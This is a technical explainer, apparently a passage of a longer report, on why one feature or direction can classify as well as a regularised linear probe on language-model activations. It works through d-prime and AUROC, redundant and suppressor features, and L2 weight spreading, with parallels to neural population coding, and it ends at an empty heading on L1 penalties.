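# Why a single probing direction can match a classifier built on many features

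## Features, probes and the comparison at issue

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information, such as whether a passage is in French or a request is harmful. Training a probe does not change the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points. Researchers now train probes on language models too, partly as a safety tool, because a probe takes little compute to run and can detect information that the model's output does not reveal.

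A probe on a language model normally takes thousands of numbers as input, but one of those numbers, or one simply computed combination of them, often classifies about as well as a regularised classifier given all of them, and sometimes better.

### Activations, features and linear probes

One example task is flagging harmful requests. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, pairs safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with unsafe ones that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, called the prompt's activation at that layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest with four language models. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, which Tsatsos averaged over the last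 eight tokens (word pieces) of the prompt.

In this report, a feature is one number computed from an activation and given to a classifier, such as a number that goes up when a request is harmful. Harmfulness itself is not a feature in this sense. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a property of the input that most humans would recognise, and notes that the field has no agreed definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses it for any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model computes that number.

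Three kinds of feature come up repeatedly. The plainest is a neuron, the output of one unit in the network.

A feature can also be a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned dictionary that represents an activation as a few active entries from a very long list. The SAE used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) converts each 768-number activation in GPT-2 small, an early language model, into 24,576 latents, most of them zero on any given prompt. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable thing. For example, one latent in this SAE is labelled "cryptographic keys".

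The last kind is the score along a concept vector. A direction is a vector in activation space, and a concept vector is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept such as harmfulness. One simple way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the mean activation of harmless prompts from the mean activation of harmful ones, which gives the mean-difference direction. Projecting a new activation onto this direction (taking the dot product of the two vectors) gives one score.

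A linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Its score is

$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ an offset, and the probe flags a prompt when $s$ is above zero. Logistic regression is the usual way to choose the weights. It converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels of the training prompts as probable as possible.

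With many features and few prompts, this procedure can produce large weights that fit chance patterns in the training set, so practitioners add a penalty to the quantity being minimised. An L2 penalty (ridge) adds $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and shrinks all the weights towards zero. An L1 penalty (lasso) adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ and sets many weights to exactly zero. Tsatsos used the Python library scikit-learn, in which a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty, and kept the default $C = 1$. Before fitting, Tsatsos standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominated merely because its values were large.

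The full classifier is a linear probe fitted on all the available features together. It is compared with the best single feature, the one that best separates the classes by itself on data not used for testing. Choosing the feature on separate data matters because, with 24,576 candidates, some will separate the classes well on any particular test set by luck.

### Separation and AUROC

Suppose each prompt has a score, computed from one feature or from a thousand. The separation, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the mean scores of the harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the score within a class. When $d' = 2$, the means are two standard deviations apart.

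The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them or moving the threshold doesn't change it.

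If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the two measures determine each other. Tsatsos gives the derivation. Draw one harmful and one harmless prompt and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is itself normal, with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of two independent draws add. The harmful prompt wins whenever the difference is positive, so

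$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $d' = 2$ this is $\Phi(1.414)$, or 0.92.

| Separation $d'$ | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.998 |

AUROC rises more slowly as separation increases. Going from $d' = 1$ to $d' = 2$ adds 0.16 to the AUROC, while going from 3 to 4 adds about 0.015, so two classifiers that both score "about 0.99" may differ a good deal in separation. The effect is noticeable at lower scores too. Tsatsos's probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, a gap of only 0.05. Under the normal model, those scores correspond to $d'$ of about 1.65 and 2.10, so the best probe had over a quarter more separation than the worst.

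The conversion can be badly wrong for SAE latents, because a latent that is usually zero is far from normally distributed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for latents that predict when GPT-2 small will complete a sentence with the wrong name. For their top latent, the class means were 2.93 pooled standard deviations apart, which converts to an AUROC of 0.98, but they measured 0.839. The latent was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, so the other 19 failures tied at zero with nearly all the successes. Counting only whether the latent was active gives $(1 + 42/61 - 3/239)/2$, or 0.84, close to the measured value. Computing the AUROC directly from the scores is safer for sparse features.

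### What "one direction" can mean

A two-class linear probe uses a single direction, however many features it has, because its score $w \cdot x + b$ depends on $x$ only through the component of $x$ along $w$. If the features are raw activations, $w$ is a direction in activation space. If the features are scores along concept vectors, the probe still uses a single direction in activation space, since a weighted sum of projections is a projection onto the weighted sum of the vectors. With SAE latents, the direction lies in latent space rather than activation space, because the autoencoder applies a non-linear cut-off before it outputs them.

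So the claim that one direction matches the full classifier is ambiguous, and the literature contains at least three versions of it.

The main comparison is between one feature and a weighted sum of many. Gurnee and colleagues study it with what they call k-sparse probes, linear classifiers in which at most $k$ neurons have a non-zero weight. With $k = 1$ the probe uses a single neuron, and raising $k$ moves it step by step towards the full classifier. If two features are the axes of a sheet of graph paper, the one-feature classifier has to use one of the axes, while the full classifier can use any line through the origin. Each classifier ends up with one direction, but the full classifier has more directions to choose from.

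A closely related comparison is between the mean-difference direction and a fitted probe, both of which use every feature. The mean-difference direction weights each feature by the gap between its class means, regardless of the other features, whereas a fitted probe can account for how the features vary together. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two as safety probes, using logistic regression with an L2 penalty as the fitted probe, and notes that the mean difference requires no learning. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the fitted probe a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the mean difference a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

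The gap between the fitted direction and the mean-difference direction varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between them of 0.94 to 0.99 in three combinations of model and concept (1 would mean identical directions) and 0.80 in a fourth, where the classes overlapped more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) finds that a mean-difference direction, a version of it corrected for covariance and a logistic-regression direction classify equally well even though they differ. This comparison belongs with the one-feature question because both depend on the correlations between features, the penalty and the sample size. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) places the two directions at opposite ends of one family, where changing a single regularisation setting moves from the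 fitted direction to the mean-difference direction.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies how a model's activations differ between reasoning and factual recall, describes its key test as "one direction vs. full 1024-D probe", where the one direction is the mean difference. The test can show that a direction computed by subtraction does as well as a fitted one. The paper makes the stronger claim that a single direction describes the separation well if the two match. But the 1,024-dimensional probe is a two-class logistic regression, so it also uses a single direction, and would do so even if the mean difference had failed to match it.

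The remaining version compares one direction with a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. It arises when the label has more than two values or the structure is non-linear. The probes of Alain and Bengio have one row of weights for each class, and sorting requests into harmless, weapons, fraud and self-harm can take up to three independent directions. For non-linear structure, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a concept may occupy a subspace spanned by several vectors. For example, harmless prompts might form a tight cluster with harmful ones scattered around it on every side. Any single projection would then mix the two classes, so a linear probe on all the features would fail, as would a single feature. There is no match to explain in that case, so what follows covers only two-valued labels and linear probes.

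### Why a tie needs explaining

With unlimited labelled prompts and no penalty, the full classifier can match the best single feature by giving it a weight of 1 (or −1, if the feature goes down for harmful requests) and all the others a weight of 0. This weighted sum ranks every prompt exactly as the feature does. The best weighted sum therefore cannot have a lower AUROC than the best single feature, and it will have a higher one whenever some other feature adds anything.

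The guarantee covers the best weighted sum, but logistic regression does not directly maximize AUROC. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out, however, that when the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance (the same spreads and correlations), logistic regression estimates a direction whose AUROC no other score can exceed. Medical statisticians have met the same problem when combining several blood markers into one test. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* credits Su and Liu with an explicit formula for the best weighted sum of normally distributed markers, which works even when the sick and the healthy have different covariances.

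Real probes meet neither condition. Tsatsos fitted up to 5,120 weights, depending on the model, to at most 450 prompts, and used a penalty. Dropping the penalty would not have restored the guarantee. When there are more features than examples and some direction separates the training classes perfectly, a logistic probe approaches the direction with the widest margin between those classes as the penalty shrinks to zero. That direction may not be the best one for new prompts.

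An explanation also has to allow for cases where a single feature does not match a classifier with more inputs. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, the top latent scored 0.839, the top five together 0.838 and the top ten 0.837, so adding nine latents did not improve the score, but all 24,576 together reached 0.933. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, a single SAE latent did much worse than a linear probe on the activations.

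Three causes can produce a match:

- Redundancy: when the other features carry the same information as the best one, even the ideal weighted sum has nothing to add to it.
- Weight spreading: an L2 penalty divides the weight for one signal among correlated features, including noisier ones, so that the fitted sum can fall short of the ideal sum.
- Estimation error: a small sample fixes thousands of weights only roughly, and the errors can cost more separation than the extra features bring.

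A feature is redundant if it adds no separation once the others are known, and complementary if it adds some, even if it is useless alone. Which it is depends partly on the within-class correlation ($\rho$), the correlation between two features among examples of the same class. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a study of scans that track how fast the stomach empties, found that weighted sums of its measurements usually outperformed single measurements. The paper also describes a simulation, without printing its results, in which this gain shrank as the correlation rose and became small from about 0.7 upwards. Small samples also caused estimation error, making the fitted weights vary widely.

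Redundancy among features can explain why a single feature matches the full classifier, even with unlimited data, but not why it does better. If a single feature outperforms the full classifier by more than the noise in the test set, the classifier's fitted weights are not the best ones, and the first things to check are the regularization penalty and the amount of training data.

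## When a further feature adds no information

Suppose one feature already separates harmful from harmless prompts, and a researcher considers adding another. How much the second feature can help depends on how well each feature separates the classes alone and on the within-class correlation between them. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, these three values determine the best separation that any weighted sum of the two features can reach.

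### Two features

We rescale each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 within a class. A feature's separation is then the gap between its class means, $d_1$ for feature 1 and $d_2$ for feature 2. The features' values on a prompt are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their within-class correlation is $\rho$.

It helps to remove from feature 2 the part that it shares with feature 1. What remains is

$$r = x_2 - \rho x_1.$$

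Within a class, the covariance of $r$ with $x_1$ is $\rho - \rho = 0$, and the variance of $r$ is $1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2$. The class means of $r$ differ by $d_2 - \rho d_1$, so its separation is $(d_2 - \rho d_1)/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is negative if the mean of $r$ is lower for harmful prompts.

Any weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is also a weighted sum of $x_1$ and $r$, so it is enough to find the best combination of these two uncorrelated scores. Scale both to a standard deviation of 1, call their gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, and give them weights $a$ and $b$. The combined score has a gap of $ag_1 + bg_2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to the gaps, and it then equals $\sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2}$. In other words, squared separations add when scores are uncorrelated, which gives

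$$d'^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - \rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The best weights on the original features are proportional to $d_1 - \rho d_2$ for feature 1 and $d_2 - \rho d_1$ for feature 2. The formula for $d'$ holds for linear scores whatever the shape of the distributions. If the distributions are normal, no non-linear rule can do better.

The table gives the separation of the best weighted sum when feature 1 has $d_1 = 2$.

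| Separation of feature 2 alone | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.31 | 2.05 |
| 1.8 | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 4.59 |

Each column contains one entry of exactly 2.00, where feature 2 adds nothing because $d_2 = \rho d_1$. Among harmful and harmless prompts with the same value of feature 1, the average values of feature 2 differ by $d_2 - \rho d_1$. When this difference is zero, feature 2 has the same distribution in both groups, so it cannot help to tell them apart once feature 1 is known. One example is a noisy copy of feature 1. If feature 2 is $\rho x_1$ plus noise unrelated to the class, its gap is $\rho d_1$ and its correlation with feature 1 is $\rho$.

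Any small deviation breaks exact redundancy, but near-redundancy is enough to produce an apparent tie. At $\rho = 0.9$, adding a feature just as good as feature 1 raises the separation from 2.00 to 2.05, which under the normal model raises the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.927. A difference that small could easily go undetected with a test set of a few hundred prompts.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, show that combining two equally good features can help a lot or not at all. They put the class centres at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. When the features are independent with standard deviation 1, each has a separation of 2, and their sum has a separation of 2.83 because averaging two independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. They then stretch both classes to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ along the line that joins the centres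 and squeeze them to 0.1 perpendicular to it, which raises the within-class correlation to 0.99. Each feature on its own has almost the same distribution as before, but the sum now separates the classes no better than either feature alone.

In another of their examples, each class is wide perpendicular to the line between the class centres and narrow along it. Swapping the two standard deviations gives a correlation of −0.99 and a separation of 28 for the pair. Each feature alone still has a separation of 2, so the individual features do not distinguish this case from the redundant one.

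For equally good features, a positive correlation always reduces the benefit of having both. For unequal features, it can reduce or increase the benefit. With $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1$, the combined separation falls from 2.24 at $\rho = 0$ to 2.00 at $\rho = 0.5$, returns to 2.24 at $\rho = 0.8$, and grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. Kontoyiannis and Lucena, in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, found a related effect with two equally noisy observations of a signal, which are often more valuable when correlated than when independent.

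### How a useless feature can help

The largest number in the table, 4.59, comes from adding a feature that does not separate the classes on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it cancels noise in another feature.

XSTest suggests how such a case could arise. Its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, so a feature that responds only to those words would separate the two classes poorly or not at all. Suppose feature 1 rises with both harmful intent and alarming words, while feature 2 rises with alarming words alone. Most of the variation in feature 1 within each class then comes from the words, which feature 2 measures, so subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 leaves a clearer measure of intent.

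With $d_1 = 2$, $d_2 = 0$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the best score is $x_1 - 0.9x_2$. The gap between the class means stays at 2, since feature 2 has the same mean in both classes. The variance drops from 1 to $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, so the standard deviation is about 0.436 and the gap is about 4.59 standard deviations.

Something similar happens in the row above, where $d_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The best weights there are proportional to 1.1 and −0.8. Feature 2 is higher for harmful prompts, yet the best probe gives it a negative weight because it is more useful for measuring the noise in feature 1 than for detecting harmful prompts. So the sign of a feature's weight is a poor guide to which class has higher values of that feature.

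Hamilton (1987), in *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, gives an extreme example from regression, where the aim is to predict a number rather than a class. In a data set of 15 observations, one predictor is uncorrelated with the outcome and the other has a squared correlation of 0.19 with it. The correlation between the two predictors is 0.9 in magnitude, yet together they predict the outcome perfectly. Hamilton wrote the paper to correct textbooks that treated correlated predictors as if they could contain only overlapping information. One book he cites recommended omitting all but one of the "redundant" variables before fitting a regression, which would make perfect prediction impossible here.

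A suppressor's benefit depends on the correlation holding in new data. If a probe still uses the score $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ on prompts where $\rho$ has fallen to 0.5, its separation drops from 4.59 to 2.10. If $\rho$ falls to zero, the separation is 1.49, lower than feature 1 alone gives.

### Choosing features by their individual scores

To build a small probe from uncorrelated normal features, it is correct to rank them by how well each one works alone and keep the top few, since their squared separations add. This method can fail badly when features correlate. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best feature in the table to add to feature 1 is the one with no separation, and the worst is the one with a separation of 1.8.

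Guyon and Elisseeff discuss a common criticism of feature ranking, that it tends to pick a redundant subset. Features that respond to the same thing will score about equally well and end up together near the top. That would explain part of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's result, in which the top SAE latent scored as well as the top ten together, while the full set did better. The top ten may be near-copies of each other, with complementary latents further down the ranking.

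When features are not normally distributed, ranking them individually can mislead even if they are independent within each class. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, constructed two yes-or-no tests, one of which has a lower error rate when each is used once. Two independent runs of the worse test nevertheless have a lower error rate than two runs of the better test or one run of each.

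In a made-up example that reproduces this ordering, half of all prompts are harmful. Test A gives the wrong answer on 10% of prompts in each class. Test B never fires on a harmless prompt and fires on 70% of harmful ones, so its overall error rate is 15%, and A is the better single test. If errors are independent across runs, running A a second time doesn't help, because both classes are equally likely when the two runs disagree, and the error rate stays at 10%. Running B a second time catches 70% of the harmful prompts that the first run missed, which lowers its error rate to 4.5%. Running each test once and combining the results gives an error rate of 6.5%.

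This matters for SAE latents because many behave more like B than like a normally distributed score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's top latent, for example, rarely fired on a success but missed many failures. Adding a second latent of that kind could help a lot if it fired on failures the first one missed, but would add almost nothing if it fired on the same ones.

### Many equally good features

A probe usually has far more than two features. Suppose there are $N$ of them, each with separation $d$, and every pair has the same within-class correlation $\rho$, which is zero or positive. By symmetry the best probe gives them equal weights. Their sum has a gap of $Nd$. Its variance is $N$, from the individual variances, plus $N(N-1)\rho$, from the covariances of all the pairs. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

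$$d'^2 = \frac{Nd^2}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

As $N$ grows, $d'^2$ approaches $d^2/\rho$, so the separation can never exceed $d/\sqrt{\rho}$ however many features the probe has. With $d = 2$:

| Number of features | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.12$ | $\rho = 0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.70 | 4.39 | 6.32 |
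| 100 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 5.57 | 20.0 |
| No limit | 2.11 | 2.83 | 5.77 | unbounded |

The ceiling exists because the features share some of their noise. Each feature can be split into the signal, a shared noise term with variance $\rho$, and a private noise term with variance $1-\rho$. Averaging $N$ features reduces the variance of the private noise to $(1-\rho)/N$ but leaves the shared noise unchanged.

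At $\rho = 0.9$, a probe with a hundred good features has almost the same separation as a probe with one, and the AUROC rises only from 0.92 to 0.93. At $\rho = 0.5$ it would reach 0.98, which most researchers would not call a match. The first few features provide most of the available gain. With two equally good features, separation improves by a factor of $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, which is an 8% gain at $\rho = 0.7$. The gain in the gastric-emptying simulation became small at about the same correlation.

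The ceiling is less robust than it looks, however, because it relies on every feature having the same separation. Keep the correlation equal for all pairs, but let the individual separations vary, with mean $m$ and variance $v$ across the features. The formula becomes

$$d'^2 = \frac{Nm^2}{1+(N-1)\rho} + \frac{Nv}{1-\rho}.$$

The new term grows in proportion to $N$, without limit. For example, if a hundred features have $\rho = 0.9$, and half have a separation of 2.2 and the other half 1.8, the mean is still 2 and the variance is only 0.04. But the best weighted sum has a separation of 6.67, compared with 2.11 when every feature has a separation of 2.

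The extra separation comes from the same mechanism as the suppressor. Subtracting the average of the weaker fifty features from the average of the stronger fifty cancels the shared noise completely and leaves a gap of 0.4. The remaining private noise has a standard deviation of 0.063, so this difference alone has a separation of 6.3.

Highly correlated good features are redundant only if their shared noise affects each feature in proportion to that feature's gap between the classes. Any combination that cancels the noise then cancels the signal as well. Noisy readings of one underlying quantity have this property. Suppose a model forms a single internal estimate of harmfulness, and many features are copies of it, each with a little noise of its own. If the estimate is wrong for some prompt, the error will shift all the features in the same proportions as a real difference in harmfulness would.

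### Correlation within a class and correlation in the pooled data

These formulas use the correlation among prompts of the same class. Researchers checking for duplicate features may instead compute the correlation over both classes together, which can be very different.

Two features that both rise for harmful prompts will correlate in the pooled data even if their noise is independent, simply because both are high in one class and low in the other. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, each class mean lies half a gap from the overall mean. This adds $d_1^2/4$ and $d_2^2/4$ to the variances of the features and $d_1d_2/4$ to their covariance, so the pooled correlation is

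$$\frac{\rho + d_1d_2/4}{\sqrt{(1+d_1^2/4)(1+d_2^2/4)}}.$$

For two features with $d = 2$ and independent noise, the pooled correlation equals $1/2$. These features are fully complementary, since their squared separations add, so a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that they overlap. The pooled correlation also changes with the mix of classes, and falls to 0.16 if only 5% of the prompts are harmful.

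The table compares the two correlations for several possible partners of a feature with $d_1 = 2$, with balanced classes.

| Separation of feature 2 alone | Within-class correlation | Pooled correlation | Best $d'$ of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 4.59 |

The last two rows have nearly identical pooled correlations, but feature 2 is exactly redundant in one and more than doubles the separation in the other. A pooled correlation proves redundancy by itself only when it is exactly 1 or −1, because one feature is then a rescaled copy of the other across both classes. Even a perfect within-class correlation does not prove redundancy. If two features have perfectly correlated noise but different separations, subtracting one from the other removes all the noise and leaves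 part of the signal, so the pair separates the classes without error.

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction when comparing two neurons. The review *Neural population coding* explains that a signal correlation measures how similarly the neurons' average responses vary across stimuli, while a noise correlation measures how their responses vary together over repeated presentations of the same stimulus. A pooled correlation mixes the two.

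### Pooling neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists encountered a version of the probing puzzle when they compared single neurons with whole animals. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, note that a single neuron can often detect a subtle change in a stimulus as well as a trained observer can. This is puzzling because the observer has many neurons to draw on, and averaging them should remove most of their individual noise, making the observer far more sensitive than one neuron.

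To find out, they recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while repeating the same stimulus. The neurons' spike counts, the number of electrical pulses each one fired, had an average correlation of only 0.12. In their theoretical analysis, even this weak correlation can severely limit what a pool of neurons can signal.

Under the formula for $N$ equal features, a hundred neurons with independent noise would have ten times the separation of one. At $\rho = 0.12$ they have 2.8 times, and an unlimited number would have 2.9 times. Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, report that the benefit also levels off at about a hundred neurons in simulations, and propose that pools of roughly this size are the basic signalling units of the cortex. The correlation therefore explains much of the puzzle, but not all of it in this simple model, because an ideal pool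 would still be nearly three times as sensitive as a single neuron.

The value of 0.12 is not a reliable estimate for language models. In these experiments, noise is the variation in a neuron's response across repeated presentations of one stimulus. A model normally produces the same activation every time it processes the same prompt, so a probe's within-class variation comes from differences between prompts, such as topic, length and vocabulary. Within-class correlations among a model's features could therefore be much higher or lower than those among neurons.

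The example with separations of 2.2 and 1.8 shows why later work in neuroscience moved from the average size of the correlations to their pattern. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews theoretical and experimental studies in which correlated noise was harmless or even appreciably beneficial. The correlations that do impose a ceiling are called differential correlations. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes them as noise that looks exactly like the signal, so adding more neurons cannot average it away.

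Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the list of gaps between the class means, one for each feature, and suppose that part of the noise moves all the features along $\mathbf{d}$ by a random multiple with variance $\varepsilon$. A probe with weights $w$ has a gap of $w \cdot \mathbf{d}$ between its mean scores for the two classes, and this noise alone adds $\varepsilon(w \cdot \mathbf{d})^2$ to the variance of its score. The squared gap divided by the variance therefore cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$, for any weights and any number of features. If $\varepsilon = 0.25$, for example, no linear probe can have a separation above 2. The earlier ceiling of $d^2/\rho$ is the special case in which all the gaps are equal and $\varepsilon = \rho/d^2$.

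Such noise is plausible in the brain because, as *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out, a large population of neurons often receives its information from a much smaller one. The larger population cannot contain more information than it receives, and it inherits the noise of its input along with the signal. Likewise, an SAE's latents cannot contain more information about a prompt than the much shorter activation from which it computes them, although the non-linear cut-off can make some of that information easier for a linear probe to use.

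Researchers still dispute whether real populations of neurons reach a ceiling. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* tested how well a linear decoder could use recorded activity to distinguish pairs of movement directions, and found that noise correlations limit the information. Its measure, linear Fisher information, is closely related to $d'$ and likewise adds up across uncorrelated populations.

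Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reach the opposite conclusion about a ceiling. They analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. The mice viewed striped patterns at angles between 43° and 47°, and the classification task was to tell angles up to 45° from larger ones. The researchers computed the information in a group of neurons by splitting the noise into uncorrelated components, dividing the squared signal along each component by the noise variance along it, and adding up the results. A component can cause a ceiling only if its variance grows as fast as the number of neurons and enough of the signal lies along it.

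Moosavi and colleagues found noise components that grew in this way, and the signal lay disproportionately along the stronger ones. They summarise this alignment with an exponent. In one mouse, the exponent would have had to exceed 1.86 for the information to level off, and they estimated it at 1.42. The exponent was below the critical value in all five mice, even after they corrected for the limited number of trials. The conclusion that the information does not level off rests on extrapolation, since it assumes that the patterns measured in groups of recorded neurons continue in much larger populations.

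But a population can be highly redundant without having a ceiling on its information. In the fitted model for the mouse with the estimate of 1.42, information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. Doubling a large population would then raise $d'$ by about 20%, compared with 41% if the neurons were independent.

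## How regularisation divides weight among correlated features

The best weighted sums in the previous section are those a probe would learn with unlimited data and no penalty. An L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated features because it penalises one large weight more than several small ones with the same total. This makes individual weights hard to interpret, and a strong enough penalty can make the full classifier worse than its best single feature.

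### Identical copies

Suppose $m$ features are exact copies of one another. Only their total weight $W$ affects the score, but the penalty depends on how the probe divides that total. Putting all of it on one copy costs $\lambda W^2$. Giving each copy $W/m$ costs

$$\lambda \cdot m\left(\frac{W}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda W^2}{m},$$

and no other division costs less. The group therefore behaves like a single feature with a penalty of strength $\lambda/m$.

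The size of the effect is easiest to work out for squared error, where the probe predicts the label $y$ as a number. Subtract the means from $x$ and $y$, so that no offset is needed. For one feature and $n$ training examples, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

For a single feature, setting the derivative of the ridge regression loss to zero gives $w = c/(\sigma^2 + \lambda/n)$, where $c$ is the covariance of the feature with the label, $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance, $\lambda$ is the penalty strength and $n$ is the number of examples. For $m$ identical copies of the feature, replacing $\lambda$ by $\lambda/m$ gives the total weight, which is split equally among the copies. If $c$, $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda/n$ all equal 1, a single feature gets a weight of 1/2, two copies get 1/3 each (2/3 in total), and ten copies get 1/11 each (10/11 in total).

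| Number of copies | Total weight | Weight of each copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the weights would sum to 1. The penalty halves the weight of a lone feature but barely reduces the total weight of a group of a hundred copies, even though each copy's weight is only about 0.01.

So a feature can predict the label well and still get a small weight. Suppose the probe also has a feature that is uncorrelated with the ten copies and whose covariance with the label is half as large. Its weight is 0.25, nearly three times the weight of each copy, so a researcher who ranked the features by weight would put the weakest one first. Deleting one copy and refitting the probe would also be misleading, because the weights of the other nine would increase and the total would fall only from 0.91 to 0.90.

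### Near-copies

Exact copies are rare, but features that are only similar also receive similar weights. Statisticians call this the grouping effect. Zou and Hastie proved a result of this kind in 2005 for the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. *A Component Lasso* (Hussami and Tibshirani, 2013) explains that the proof puts an upper bound on the difference between the weights of highly correlated features.

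For a pure L2 penalty, a similar bound takes only a few lines. Let $e_i$ be the probe's error on training example $i$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so

$$\lambda w_j = \sum_i x_{ij}e_i .$$

Subtract the same equation for another feature $k$:

$$\lambda (w_j - w_k) = \sum_i (x_{ij} - x_{ik})\,e_i .$$

If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$ in the training set, the squared differences $(x_{ij}-x_{ik})^2$ add up to $2n(1-r)$. The squared errors cannot add up to more than $n s_y^2$, where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the label, because setting every weight to zero would already achieve that. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists, then gives

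$$|w_j - w_k| \le \frac{s_y\sqrt{2(1-r)}}{\lambda/n}.$$

With $s_y = 1$ and $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights of two features that correlate at 0.99 can differ by at most 0.14. Exact copies always get equal weights, because the bound is zero at any positive $\lambda$. The bound is too loose to be useful when the correlation is moderate or the penalty is weak. The correlation must be pooled over all the training examples, since the fit uses them all at once.

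With just two features, the difference has an exact formula. If their covariances with the label are $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$w_2 - w_1 = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{1 - r + \lambda/n}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.99$, $c_1 = 0.50$ and $c_2 = 0.51$. The gap between the two covariances could easily be due to chance. Without a penalty, the denominator is 0.01 and the weights are −0.25 and 0.75. If another sample reversed the covariances, the weights would swap and each would change sign. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights are 0.16 and 0.17, so swapping them would hardly matter. An L2 penalty therefore makes the weights of nearly identical features more stable by making them more alike.

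### What an L1 penalty does instead

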